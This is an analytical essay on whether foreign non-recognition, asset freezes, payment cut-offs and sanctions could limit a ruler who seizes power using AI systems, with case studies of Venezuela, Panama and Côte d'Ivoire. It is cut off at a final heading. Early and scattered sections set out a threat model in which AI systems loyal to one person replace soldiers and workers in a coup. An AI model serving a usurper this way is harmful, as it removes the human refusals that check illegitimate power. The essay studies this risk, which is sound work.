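# Foreign Recognition, Sanctions and Financial Access as Limits on Rulers Who Seize Power with AI

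## What other states can withhold from a new ruler

When someone takes control of a country by force or fraud, other governments can refuse to recognize the new government, block the money the country keeps abroad, stop their own banks from handling the new government's payments, and restrict trade. States have tried all of these against military juntas, presidents who would not leave after losing an election, and insurgents who won a civil war, with very mixed results. Governments face this choice often. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a handbook for American officials, plotters have attempted more than 490 coups since 1950, including those that failed.

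Advanced AI makes these refusals more important. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, so a ruler has to keep enough of them content. Sufficiently capable AI systems loyal to one person could replace them, and a strike or mutiny would then lose most of its force. The three researchers mean AI that surpasses top human experts and can run robots that do a soldier's or labourer's work, which was well beyond the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025.

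Their argument concerns people whom the ruler commands. The ruler does not command foreign central banks, chipmakers and finance ministries, and cannot replace them by automating the civil service. A ruler who needed nobody's help at home might therefore still depend on other countries. How much that would matter depends on how far foreign refusals have constrained past rulers who seized power, and on whether a country with very capable AI could make for itself what it used to buy. It would not matter at all if a coup in the country that leads in AI ended with its leaders dominating every other state, which Forethought warns could happen, because outsiders would then have nothing left to withhold.

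### Illegitimate and unrecognised

An illegitimate regime is a government that took or kept power by force or fraud, against its country's own constitutional rules. This includes a general who seizes power in a military coup and an elected president who dissolves the legislature or ignores a lost election (a self-coup). Coup leaders often have strong public backing at first, and the ruler they overthrow may also have come to power by a coup, but their regimes are still illegitimate under this definition.

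States recognise another state when they accept that it exists as a member of the international system, and they recognise a government when they treat a particular group as entitled to act for that country. The dispute over Afghanistan, for example, is about who speaks for the country, not whether it exists. Recognition of a government matters because international law depends largely on the consent of governments, as Cole, Hachem and Hathaway (2025) point out in *Recognition Rules*, so somebody has to be able to sign a treaty, invite in foreign troops or spend the state's assets. Each state decides for itself which government to recognise, so different states can recognise rival governments of the same country.

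Most illegitimate regimes are recognised by other states. Anderson (2025), in *Recognition, between Domestic and International Law*, describes broad acceptance that whoever effectively controls a state's people and territory is its government in fact ("de facto"), while each state can choose whether to grant formal ("de jure") recognition. Britain stopped formally recognising governments. In a written answer to the UK Parliament (*HL Deb 28 April 1980 vol 408 cc1121-2WA*, 1980), the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, explained that Britain would recognise only states. It would decide how to deal with unconstitutional regimes by asking whether they could "of themselves" exercise effective control and seemed likely to continue doing so. The law also does not require a government to be democratic before others recognise it, as the jurist Erika de Wet concludes and Roth (2015) agrees in *Whither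 Democratic Legitimism*.

A test of this kind would favor a ruler with an AI army. The ruler must have control and be likely to keep it, and having machines that never desert would be evidence of both.

Governments depart from the test when they want to. The United States recognised opposition movements that held little territory in Libya and Venezuela, and withheld recognition from the Taliban, who hold nearly all of Afghanistan. Anderson notes that critics regard such decisions as possible unlawful interference. The consequences are also hard to predict because recognition has no single agreed meaning, as Beechert (2025) complains in *The Law and Politics of International Recognition*.

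### Recognition, money, payments and trade

Other states can withhold recognition, access to assets already held abroad, access to payment networks, and trade. A government can have some of these without the others, although people often describe a regime as "isolated" as if that were a single condition.

Most of the assets in question are foreign reserves, which are the foreign currency, securities and gold that a central bank owns. The IMF's reporting guide, *Official Reserve Assets and Other Foreign Currency Assets (Approximate Market Value)* (2011), defines them as external assets "readily available to and controlled by monetary authorities". They are "external" because, apart from gold in a vault at home, they are claims on somebody in another country, and that country's government can forbid payment. It does this through an asset freeze, under which the central bank still owns the reserves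 but cannot use or move them.

Venezuela shows that recognition can give a government some kinds of access and not others. In March 2019 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to member governments in difficulty, suspended its dealings with the country because of a dispute over who governed it. Venezuela lost the use of its special drawing rights (SDRs), reserve assets that the IMF issues and that a member government can exchange for hard currency. On 16 April 2026 the IMF (2026) announced that it was dealing with Caracas again, under acting president Delcy Rodríguez. In a set of questions and answers, the IMF (2026) explained that it did so because members with more than half of the votes now recognised or dealt with her administration. The World Bank (2026) resumed dealings the same day, based on the IMF's poll.

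*IMF, World Bank say they are resuming dealings with Venezuela* (George, 2026), a Reuters report, said that billions of dollars in IMF special drawing rights might become available. By July the government had drawn $346 million to rebuild after earthquakes, according to *Venezuela Unfreezes $346M in IMF Reserves After Quakes* (Martinez, 2026). But London still held Venezuela's gold. *The IMF Counted Votes on Venezuela. Britain Uses a Different Rule* (Lopez, 2026) said that the IMF had released $4.9 billion and that a poll of IMF members does not settle the matter for the Bank of England.

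A government can also give people control of a foreign state's assets without recognising them as that state's government. Under a 1941 American law, a bank that holds a foreign state's money is safe from lawsuits if it obeys whomever the State Department certifies as that state's representative. Congress wrote the law for governments that the Nazis had driven into exile. Anderson recounts that the Biden administration used it in 2022 to let two former Afghan officials move part of the Afghan central bank's assets into a private trust, although the United States recognised no government of Afghanistan.

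Access to payment networks is also separate from recognition. A payment abroad usually passes through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and pay out in their own currency. The banks send one another instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium. In 2022 Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves and had several large Russian banks removed from SWIFT, but they still treated Vladimir Putin's government as the government of Russia. The United States withdrew recognition from Taiwan's government in 1979, but Congress then ordered that American laws continue to apply to Taiwan as before, so trade and finance continued.

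Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, aid, travel or assets that a state imposes to change or punish a government's conduct. Targeted sanctions, such as asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes, restrict particular people or goods. Broad sanctions, such as trade embargoes and closed borders, affect the whole population. The Council on Foreign Relations judges targeted sanctions generally more effective and easier to sustain, because broad ones harm and anger the population. Third-country trade, in which states outside the sanctions take over the trade or let goods pass through their territory, weakens both kinds.

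### Five ways a refusal could constrain a ruler

The most direct step other states can take is to withhold goods and production inputs. After General Abdourahmane Tchiani overthrew Niger's president in 2023, the West African bloc ECOWAS imposed strict sanctions and Nigeria closed its border with Niger. A country in that position has to find another supplier, make the goods itself or go without. Losing a bottleneck input, such as a machine part or an advanced chip, can stop production even when the input is a small share of the cost, because nothing can replace it in the short run.

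Refusal can also deprive a ruler of the money used to pay supporters. Officers, police and party officials expect salaries and favours, which a ruler cannot fund from frozen reserves. Venezuela's government could not use its SDRs for seven years, but Nicolás Maduro stayed in office for most of that time, so a loss of state money does not automatically leave the army unpaid. A ruler who is short of dollars can sell to other buyers, or cut spending on everyone except the army.

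Third, insiders may defect. A minister who faces a travel ban and a frozen bank account, or who concludes that the outside world has chosen another leader, may change sides while there is time. In The Gambia, Yahya Jammeh refused to accept his defeat in the December 2016 election. Foreign governments backed the winner, Adama Barrow. Several of Jammeh's ministers resigned, his army chief declined to fight, and he went into exile. But ECOWAS had also sent troops, so nobody can say how many of these people would have acted as they did because of recognition alone. The Council on Foreign Relations cautions that personal sanctions give leverage only over people with assets in the international financial system, which coup leaders in coup-prone countries rarely have. An AI executive or a minister in a rich country might well have such assets, so this caution may apply less to the coups that worry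 Forethought. In the United States, though, most of those assets would probably be held at home, out of foreigners' reach.

Hardship or encouragement from abroad might instead bring the public into the streets. Myanmar's generals faced mass protests after their 2021 coup. The United States quickly imposed sanctions and gave the regime's opponents diplomatic and other support, but this did little to change the course of the civil war that followed. Pressure on the public can also backfire, because a foreign embargo gives a ruler someone else to blame. Nigeriens criticized the closure of their border, and the junta moved closer to Russia.

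Lastly, the prospect of refusal may deter a plotter from acting at all. African Union and ECOWAS rules give those who seize power six months to restore constitutional order, partly through elections in which they may not stand, and threaten them with sanctions if they fail. American law cuts off most aid to a government when the military has deposed a duly elected leader. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers attribute periods with fewer coups to restrictions on coup governments. The evidence for deterrence is necessarily indirect, because a coup that was never attempted leaves no record.

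Threats also deter plotters only if plotters believe them, and recent practice gives some reason for doubt. Mamady Doumbouya took power in Guinea in 2021 and won a presidential election in December 2025. The United States congratulated him, and ECOWAS and the African Union lifted their sanctions. The American aid rule also probably would not cover an elected president who used AI to stay in office unlawfully, because it applies when soldiers remove an elected leader.

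Foreign pressure can leave a ruler unable to pay supporters, turn insiders against the ruler, or rouse the public. All three effects work through people inside the country, whom advanced AI might make unnecessary. AI systems have no salaries, foreign bank accounts or visas to lose. They do need electricity, chips and spare parts, so some of the pressure would shift from the ruler's ability to pay people to the ability to import goods. The effect of losing those goods does not depend on anyone's loyalty. Deterrence depends on what a plotter expects, so foreign pressure would do little to deter one who expected to need neither supporters nor imports.

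Forethought does not expect full automation to happen overnight, so a new ruler might still have soldiers to pay and officials to keep loyal for some months or years. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that foreign pressure on coup leaders is strongest early, before they have consolidated power. A new ruler would therefore be more vulnerable to an immediate refusal than to one that came after long negotiation among allies.

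### Economic harm, policy change and regime change

Researchers judge whether sanctions worked in at least three ways. An economist may compare a country's imports under sanctions with an estimate of what they would otherwise have been, and find a large fall. A political scientist may count the same episode as a failure because the government did not meet a stated demand. A researcher who studies how long rulers last will ask only whether the sanctioned ruler lost power sooner than similar rulers elsewhere.

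Niger's junta faced a closed border and strict sanctions, but it kept the deposed president under house arrest, repeatedly postponed elections and stayed in power. The sanctions put pressure on the economy without changing the junta's policy or the regime. After Gabon's 2023 coup, Washington dealt with the new ruler and bargained over the transition. The coup leader won an election in 2025 by a wide margin, so one could score the case as a change of policy under an unchanged regime. Haiti's junta did give up power, and Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the elected president it had overthrown in 1991, returned three years later. But the officers accepted amnesty and exile just as an American-led force was preparing to land, so a data set that lists Haiti under "successful pressure" cannot separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of the military threat.

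A large economic loss is therefore weak evidence that a regime is in danger. A loss endangers a ruler only if it takes away something the ruler needs and cannot replace. In most of the cases above, that was other people's support. For a ruler with a loyal AI workforce, it would more likely be a physical input.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether other states could find and withhold something a new ruler needs. Court rulings and official practice determine who may use a state's money abroad. Case histories and cross-country statistics show what happened to regimes under pressure, and surveys and experiments show how people inside a sanctioned country respond. Trade and payment records show how much business is rerouted. Evidence on whether a country can do without imports comes from past attempts to replace them with domestic production and from economic models of complete self-sufficiency,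 or autarky. The evidence on AI itself is thinner and comes mostly from export controls on chips and from scenario studies.

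## Court rulings and official practice on who may use a state's money abroad

After a coup, foreign ministries, judges and international bodies decide who may use the money that the country keeps in London, New York or Washington. For more than a century they have disagreed about whether to base that decision on who holds power or on how they got it.

### Control or lawful origin

The best-known ruling in favour of control concerned Costa Rica. In January 1917 the war minister, Federico Tinoco, overthrew the elected president. Tinoco held an election, issued a new constitution and governed for about two and a half years before leaving the country. The government that followed annulled his contracts and some of his banknotes, which hurt the Royal Bank of Canada and a British-owned oil company. Britain took their claims to arbitration before William Howard Taft, the American chief justice and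 former president.

Costa Rica argued that Britain, which had never recognised Tinoco, could not now claim that his regime had been the government. Taft disagreed in his 1923 award. He held that the regime was the government because it had peacefully controlled the whole country, regardless of how Tinoco had taken power. He treated a foreign state's refusal to recognise a regime as some evidence that it lacked control, but as much weaker evidence if the state was objecting to the regime's origins, as Woodrow Wilson's administration had. Britain still lost most of the money, because the oil concession was invalid under Tinoco's own constitution and the bank had paid out funds knowing that Tinoco would live on them in exile. The award gives lenders reason to think that a usurper's ordinary debts may bind the country after he has gone, which makes it easier for a usurper to borrow.

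Carlos Tobar, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, had proposed the opposite approach in 1907. Under the Tobar doctrine, other states refuse to recognise a government that came to power by revolution until freely elected representatives have restored constitutional rule. Central American governments wrote the idea into treaties in 1907 and 1923. The later treaty also ruled out coup leaders who went on to win an election, much as African Union rules do now. After officers overthrew El Salvador's president in December 1931, General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez took over, and the United States and El Salvador's neighbours refused to recognise him. He stayed in power anyway. The United States relented and recognised him at the start of 1934, and he ruled for another ten years.

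Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, objected to the practice of recognizing governments. Powerful states had used recognition to extract concessions from new governments, including Mexico's, and he thought it insulting for one country to judge another's rulers. Under the Estrada doctrine of 1930, Mexico would keep or withdraw its diplomats as it saw fit, without declaring whether a foreign government was legitimate.

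Britain adopted a similar practice fifty years later. Lord Lloyd-Jones recounted the history in the UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), the main judgment on Venezuela's gold. In 1951 the foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told Parliament that Britain should recognise a regime once it had effective control of most of the territory and seemed likely to keep it, whether or not Britain approved of its character. The public still tended to take recognition as approval. By 1980 ministers were tired of explaining that recognising a government that abused human rights was "simply a neutral formality", and Lord Carrington ended the practice of announcing recognition. Many other countries already made no such announcements, and in practice they usually deal with whoever is in charge.

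The effective control test favours whoever wins because it does not depend on how they won. A junta that fails the test in its first week, while fighting continues in the capital, will pass it six months later if it has crushed its opponents. Foreign states have decent reasons to accept this. They need a government that can answer for treaties, debts and the safety of their citizens, and a government in exile can do little about any of these. A test of lawful origin would also require foreign ministries to interpret another country's constitution, and they may well interpret it to suit themselves.

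Carrington's version requires a regime to exercise control "of itself", which excludes one that a foreign army keeps in place. On the same ground, a foreign ministry could perhaps exclude a ruler who relied on AI systems running on another country's servers, though no government has yet had to decide this.

### The British "one voice" rule

In Britain, ministers decide which foreign governments to recognise, and judges follow their decisions. Lawyers call this the one voice principle, after Lord Atkin's remark in a 1939 case that the state "cannot speak with two voices" on such a matter. The idea dates back to at least 1804, when Lord Eldon refused to take notice of a foreign government that Britain had not recognised, in a suit between the city of Berne and the Bank of England after the Swiss revolution.

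The rule applies when a bank holding a foreign state's property receives orders from two people who both claim to speak for that state. If the bank pays the wrong one, it may have to pay twice, so it asks a court to choose. The judge writes to the foreign secretary to ask whom the government recognises. If the reply names somebody, the judge must accept it and may not hear evidence that contradicts it. Under the act of state doctrine, English courts may not question what a foreign executive does on its own territory, so they will also accept the officials whom that person has appointed at home, and those officials can instruct the bank.

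The reply does not have to describe the facts well. In a 1924 case about Kelantan, a Malay state, the colonial secretary certified that its sultan was an independent sovereign, but enclosed documents in which the sultan had promised to follow a British adviser on almost everything. The House of Lords accepted the certificate, although Lord Carson remarked that he would have found it very hard to reach that conclusion himself. A letter can also reverse the result of a case on appeal. In *Luther v Sagor*, a company claimed goods in England that the Soviet government had seized from it in Russia and sold. The trial judge would not give effect to the seizure because Britain had not recognised the Soviet government. Britain had done so by the time of the appeal in 1921, and the company lost.

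Since 1980, though, British ministers have seldom named anyone, so judges often have no letter to follow and must work out for themselves whether a group is functioning as a government. In a case about Somalia, reported in 1993, Mr Justice Hobhouse considered whether the claimants were the constitutional government, how much of the country they administered and how stable their hold was. He also looked at Britain's dealings with them and, for marginal cases, at how many other states recognised them. He ruled that the interim government, which controlled little of Somalia, could not collect the proceeds of a cargo of rice. When ministers stay silent, a regime with firm control has a good chance in court. Sanctions aside, it is likely to lose its assets in London only if ministers take the unusual step of naming somebody else.

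### Certification in the United States

The American procedure is the 1941 law that the Biden administration later used for part of Afghanistan's reserves. Its text is in the Federal Reserve's *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits*, and it has three conditions:

- A Federal Reserve bank holds property in the name of a foreign state that the United States recognises, or in the name of that state's central bank.
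- The state's accredited representative to the United States has told the secretary of state who has authority over the property.
- The secretary of state accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the bank.

Courts must then presume that any payment on that person's order was lawful. Parallel provisions cover insured commercial banks.

The first condition concerns recognition of the state, which a coup seldom puts in doubt. The other two depend on the secretary of state, who decides which envoy to accredit and whether to accept the name the envoy submits. A regime could therefore hold the capital, the army and the central bank's headquarters and still be unable to start the procedure.

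Certification protects a bank that pays, but it does not replace any licence that the payment needs. If certain older controls on gold and foreign exchange require a licence, the secretary of state cannot certify anybody until the responsible official confirms that the licence is available.

### Votes at the IMF and seats at the United Nations

To decide which administration to deal with, the IMF follows the majority of its members' voting power, as it did over Venezuela. It counts the members that, in its words, "recognize or deal with" an administration. A country's votes depend largely on the size of its economy. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, and the G7 countries together have about two-fifths.

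The words "or deal with" mean that countries that never formally recognise governments can still count towards a majority. They also mean that a regime can gain votes through embassies and trade talks without a single member endorsing it. If neither claimant has a majority, the IMF deals with neither and can leave the money where it is for years, whereas an English court must eventually choose between them.

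At the United Nations, the General Assembly decides who may sit in a country's seat. The country's head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a letter naming its delegation. A Credentials Committee of nine countries, which by custom include China, Russia and the United States, examines the letters and reports to the Assembly. If rival authorities claim the same seat, a 1950 resolution directs the Assembly to consider the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and the circumstances of the case, criteria broad enough to justify almost any decision.

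The UN Credentials Committee often postpones its decision on who represents a country, and the diplomats who already hold the seat then keep it. Envoys of the overthrown governments of Afghanistan and Myanmar continued to represent their countries this way for years after 2021, while the Taliban and the generals governed at home. In Venezuela's case, the incumbent, President Nicolás Maduro, had the advantage. More than fifty states recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, but Maduro's diplomats kept the seat, and in October 2019 the General Assembly elected Venezuela to the Human Rights Council. A seat gives a regime a vote and a platform and helps it look normal, but it gives no authority over a bank account.

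### Venezuela's two central bank boards

The Venezuelan dispute grew out of a fight between the legislature and the courts. The opposition won the National Assembly in December 2015. Prager (2023), in *Should the Judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be Recognised*, recounts that the outgoing legislature had appointed many judges to the country's highest court, the STJ, before the new members took their seats. In August 2016 the STJ declared all the new Assembly's decisions void. In May 2018 Maduro claimed victory in a presidential election that Britain considered deeply flawed, and he began a second term on 10 January 2019. Five days later the Assembly announced that he had usurped the office and that its president, Guaidó, was interim president of the country under the constitution.

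The United States recognised Guaidó on 23 January and imposed sanctions on the state oil company five days later, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US government sanctions Petróleos de Venezuela* (2019). On 25 January Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used section 25B to certify Guaidó's authority over certain Venezuelan government and central bank accounts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and at insured banks, according to a statement quoted by UNIAN (2019). How much the accounts held is unclear. American officials would not tell reporters at the time, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Asserts Guaido's Control Over Key Venezuela Bank Accounts*.

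Britain and several European partners gave Maduro eight days to call new elections, and when he did not, Britain recognised Guaidó on 4 February. Sir Alan Duncan, a Foreign Office minister, called this a "case specific exception" to the 1980 policy. He argued that Guaidó and the Assembly had acted consistently with Venezuela's constitution, and that repression and the flight of 3.6 million people made the circumstances exceptional. Neither reason concerns who controlled the country, so for Venezuela alone Britain had adopted something close to Tobar's test. But it kept dealing with Maduro's government. The British ambassador stayed in Caracas, Maduro's stayed in London, and the Foreign Office refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's envoy.

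In July 2019 Guaidó appointed a second board of the central bank to manage its reserves abroad. The STJ annulled the appointments a week later, and Maduro's board continued to run the bank in Caracas. Both boards claimed gold at the Bank of England, then worth about $1.95 billion, and about $120 million that Deutsche Bank owed Venezuela under a gold swap. Deutsche Bank received conflicting instructions and asked the High Court to appoint receivers to hold the money. In May 2020 Maduro's board sued the Bank of England for the gold and asked for a quick hearing because of the pandemic. The Bank of England asked the court which board's instructions it should follow.

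The judges disagreed about how to read the government's answer, which only repeated the statement recognising Guaidó. Mr Justice Teare ruled in Guaidó's favour in July 2020, and the Court of Appeal overturned his decision that October. The appeal judges accepted that Britain regarded Guaidó as the person entitled to be president. But because ambassadors remained in both capitals, they thought Britain might also have implicitly accepted that Maduro was president in fact. Maduro's lawyers cited older cases from Italy's occupation of Ethiopia and the Spanish Civil War, when Britain had recognised two rival authorities at once, and argued that the one in actual control took priority.

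In December 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reading. The government had named Guaidó when a judge asked who was president. The court held that Maduro was therefore not president for any purpose and that the ambassadors were irrelevant. Guaidó's own side accepted that Maduro had at least some effective control over Venezuela. The English courts made no findings about how much, because it made no difference under the Supreme Court's view of the law.

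The remaining question was whether English courts should recognise the STJ's rulings that Guaidó's appointments were void. The act of state doctrine does not cover foreign judgments, so the justices sent this question back to the Commercial Court. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, they strongly hinted that English courts could not give effect to a foreign judgment to the extent that it depended on the view that Guaidó was not president. Mrs Justice Cockerill then refused to recognise the STJ's rulings, and the Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 30 June 2023.

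By that time there was no interim president to recognise, because the opposition's own legislators had voted in December 2022 to end Guaidó's interim government. The appeal judges decided that this did not help Maduro. Prager reports that they considered only whom Britain had recognised when Guaidó made the appointments, so a conflicting foreign judgment could not undo those appointments, whatever its date.

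Guaidó's side won in London four years after his bid for power began and half a year after it formally ended. The rulings settled who could give orders about Venezuelan property in England but had no visible effect on who governed Venezuela, where Maduro kept the army, the ministries and the oil fields. Maduro might have been stronger with the gold, but the lawsuits offer no way to measure that. They show that a ruler can lose every legal claim to his country's money in a major financial centre and stay in office.

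### After Maduro's capture

American forces captured Maduro in a night raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. Seven years of non-recognition had not removed him. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, with much of his government still in place. Venezuelans had not elected her, because the president appoints the vice-president. The United States had an alternative in the opposition's Edmundo González, whom it had described in 2024 as the country's president-elect.

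In July the US government asked for Rodríguez to be given immunity from a civil suit in Florida, on the ground that it had recognised her as head of state since March, according to Perfil's *El gobierno de Trump pidió que la Justicia de EE.UU. otorgue inmunidad* (2026). Her claim under Venezuelan law was by then doubtful. A vice-president may fill in for an absent president for 90 days, and the National Assembly can extend this by another 90. Lombardi, in *¿Por qué Delcy Rodríguez recibe inmunidad de EEUU, aunque interinato caducó*, pointed out that her interim term had expired. In September, after Rodríguez met President Trump, a State Department spokeswoman denied that the meeting was meant to give her legitimacy. The headline of La Verdad's *EE. UU. descarta que reunión entre Trump y Rodríguez legitime al gobierno* (2026) added that this was because nobody had elected her.

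The same administration gave Rodríguez the legal protection of a head of state and also said that she lacked a mandate. These positions are consistent if recognition is an instrument of policy. In 2019 Washington's official case for recognizing Guaidó was that the constitution made him president. Rodríguez could not have passed that test by July 2026, but it was probably enough that she controlled the state and was willing to work with Washington, notably on oil.

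It was also enough for the IMF, which resumed dealings on 16 April. China, Russia and others had dealt with Caracas throughout, so the change by the United States and other Western governments probably took the count past half. The $4.9 billion this released included SDRs and, according to the IMF, Venezuela's reserve tranche, the part of a member's own contribution that it can draw on freely.

The decision did not include a loan. To get one, Venezuela would have to make a formal request, commit to economic reforms and supply adequate data. By 14 May it had not asked for financing, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026). Talks so far had mostly been about economic statistics.

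London has been slower to act. Earthquakes struck Venezuela in June and had killed 3,811 people by early July. That week Rodríguez wrote to King Charles to ask for Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England, Lopez (2026) reported in *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London*. In August, after two weeks of US-brokered talks, her government and the opposition agreed to seek its return together and spend it on reconstruction, according to Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026). In late October she told her foreign ministry and attorney general's office to begin formal steps to recover it, the state broadcaster's De La Cruz (2026) reported in *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*.

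The gold has risen in value during the delay. The Venezuelan government says there are 31 tonnes, which *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026) valued in October at about $4 billion, twice the figure in the court case. The price then fell, and a month later *Caracas Says UK Official to Discuss Gold* (Ruiz, 2026) put the value at $3.6 billion.

The Bank of England still held the gold in early December. Chris Elmore, the first British minister to visit Venezuela in 16 years, met Rodríguez in Caracas, and her officials raised the matter with him. According to MercoPress' *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of England* (2026), the British embassy replied that the Bank cannot act until a new court order establishes who has authority over the reserves. La Verdad's *Gobierno británico recuerda a Venezuela que “no puede intervenir”* (2026) reported that Elmore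 said his government could not intervene.

Ministers can do more than that suggests, although it is accurate about procedure. They cannot order the Bank to hand over the gold, but every English ruling against Maduro's board rested on a ministerial statement about who was president, and a new statement would bind the courts equally. Recognising Rodríguez would not cancel Guaidó's 2019 appointments, given how the Court of Appeal treated dates. However, a recognised president could presumably appoint a new board, and English judges would have little room to question the appointment. A joint application by the government and the opposition might be even simpler, since the Bank went to court because it had two sets of instructions.

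This kind of pressure would affect a ruler who seized power with AI only to the extent that the country's wealth was held in foreign banks. The United States keeps most of its official reserves as gold on its own soil, and many other governments keep part of theirs in New York, so someone who took over in Washington would have more power to freeze other governments' assets than they would have to freeze American ones. Someone who seized power in a smaller country would have more at risk. But Rodríguez's example suggests how such a ruler might recover the money without holding an election. She controlled the country and had oil that Washington wanted, and a government with very capable AI might be able to offer foreign governments something they wanted more than oil.

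## Case histories of regimes denied recognition and funds

The United States used a 1941 law to put Venezuelan accounts in New York under Juan Guaidó's control, but Nicolás Maduro stayed in office. Three decades earlier, the same law had helped to close every bank in Panama. Panama used the American dollar as its currency, so freezing deposits in New York caused a cash shortage in Panama City within days. Panama's ruler still held on for almost two years, until American troops removed him.

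Foreign governments have tried to withhold recognition or funds from the people who seized or kept power in Haiti, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan. The results depended on what they withheld and whether the loss affected the ruler.

### Panama runs out of dollars

General Manuel Antonio Noriega commanded Panama's army and governed through civilian presidents. In February 1988 two grand juries in Florida indicted him on drug charges. President Eric Delvalle announced on 25 February that he was dismissing Noriega, but the pro-military legislature removed Delvalle instead, and he went into hiding. The United States continued to recognise Delvalle as president.

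Delvalle's ambassador in Washington hired a law firm, and one of its partners thought of using the 1941 statute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dollar May Be Achilles’ Heel of Noriega Regime* (1988). The State Department certified Delvalle's side, his lawyers went to court, and American banks stopped paying out the Panamanian government's money. Many American companies also stopped paying Noriega's government, though no one had yet ordered them to. Panamanians rushed to withdraw their savings, and on 3 March the government shut the banks.

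Noriega's government could not print its own money, and when cash ran short it missed its payroll. Workers in the electricity, telephone, water and port services walked out, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panama Orders Banks to Cash Checks* reported. On 16 March, less than two weeks after the banks closed, one of Noriega's senior officers tried to overthrow him. The timing suggests that the cash shortage encouraged the plotters, though they may well have had other reasons. The attempt failed, and Noriega purged the army of anyone whose loyalty he doubted.

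On 8 April President Reagan required American companies to withhold payments from Noriega's government, which until then had been voluntary. Some companies, including Texaco, had still paid it roughly $5.5 million, enough for partial salaries. Its income then fell to about $100,000 a day and its cash reserves to about $3 million, according to a source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Regime's Economy Seen as 'Mortally Wounded'*. Noriega stayed in power that spring, which suggests that a lack of money is not enough by itself to bring down a military ruler.

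*Economic Sanctions Against The Republic of Panama* (Witt, 1990), a paper by a colonel at the US Army War College, explains how Noriega survived. He made sure that the people whose loyalty he needed were paid, above all the soldiers, sometimes in scrip they could spend only in government-controlled shops. His own fortune came largely from drugs and graft. American companies in Panama risked confiscation of their property if they did not pay local taxes, so Washington granted exemptions and some firms evaded the rules. Witt guesses that exemptions and evasion together may have halved the sanctions' effect. The United States also never blocked dollar transfers between banks, though doing so might have hurt most. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reports that the banks partly reopened on 9 May, and customers could withdraw a quarter of their current accounts and up to $50 of their savings.

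Most Panamanians had no such protection. Unemployment doubled to about 25%, and American government auditors told Congress in July 1989 that output had fallen by 10 to 15%. Witt argues that the sanctions strengthened Noriega relative to his opponents, who were too busy feeding their families to organise. That is only partly convincing, because the opposition won at least 70% of the vote in the May 1989 election, which Noriega annulled.

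When Delvalle's term ran out at the end of August, the United States announced that Panama had no legitimate government. By then the sanctions had kept $325.8 million from the regime, according to *Message to the Congress Reporting on the Economic Sanctions Against Panama* (Bush, 1989). Part of Panama's frozen money had paid for Delvalle's embassy and consulates. Another group of officers rebelled in October 1989 and failed. In December, the legislature declared a state of war with the United States, and Panamanian soldiers shot dead an American marine officer. Bush then ordered an invasion. He lifted the sanctions on 20 December, the day the troops went in.

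### Côte d'Ivoire's account at a shared central bank

Côte d'Ivoire shares the CFA franc with seven other West African countries. Their joint central bank, the BCEAO, issues the currency and holds each government's account. Laurent Gbagbo lost the presidential election of 28 November 2010 and refused to leave. As many as 3,000 people died in the violence that followed, according to a United Nations estimate cited in Security Council Report's *Côte d’Ivoire* (2011).

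According to Security Council Report, the BCEAO recognised the winner, Alassane Ouattara, on 23 December and denied Gbagbo access to the country's funds. The currency union's finance ministers had decided that only officials chosen by the legitimate government could draw on the deposits, according to a BBC report on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. This made little difference for a month because the bank's governor, an ally of Gbagbo, kept supplying him with cash. The member states forced the governor to resign on 22 January 2011 and invited Ouattara to name a successor.

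Gbagbo responded by ordering the seizure of the BCEAO's branches in Côte d'Ivoire, on 26 January according to Security Council Report's *Chronology of Events*. This gave him the buildings, the staff and whatever was in the vaults, but he could not pay salaries in the usual way, by moving money from the state's account to the commercial banks where employees drew their wages. The BCEAO threatened to prosecute any commercial bank that worked with the seized branches. In mid-February the banks began to close, according to Arab News' *Banks close amid political crisis in Ivory Coast* (2011), and frightened customers queued to withdraw their savings.

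Ouattara had also called for a halt to exports of cocoa, the country's main crop, and most of the big international exporters complied. Gbagbo seized four international banks. The American ambassador said Gbagbo was also sending armed men to collect taxes from businesses in cash, Fox News reported in *Ivory Coast's Gbagbo seizes 4 international banks*. These methods raised some money. He had paid civil servants in full for December and January, and in early March his government said it had paid more than 60% of salaries, Cocks and Prieur reported in *Ivory Coast pays government workers as AU mediators stall*.

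Full-scale war resumed in late March, when fighters from the north, which rebels had held since a civil war in 2002, advanced on Ouattara's behalf and took most of the country within days. Many of Gbagbo's soldiers did not resist, and his army chief took refuge in the South African ambassador's residence. French and United Nations helicopters attacked Gbagbo's heavy weapons in Abidjan, and Ouattara's men captured him on 11 April. The banks reopened on 28 April after ten weeks of closure, Coulibaly and Aboa reported for Reuters, and the new government set aside $395 million for two months of unpaid public salaries.

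Those unpaid salaries make Côte d'Ivoire the best case for the view that cutting off a ruler's money can weaken his control of his own forces. But the soldiers who stayed at home in March also faced an advancing army with foreign backing, and the freeze had been in full effect for only about two months. Nobody can tell from this one collapse how much the freeze and the advancing army each mattered. Gbagbo's most committed fighters, around his residence, kept fighting until helicopters and ground troops defeated them.

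### Mali and Niger keep the currency and lose the sanctions

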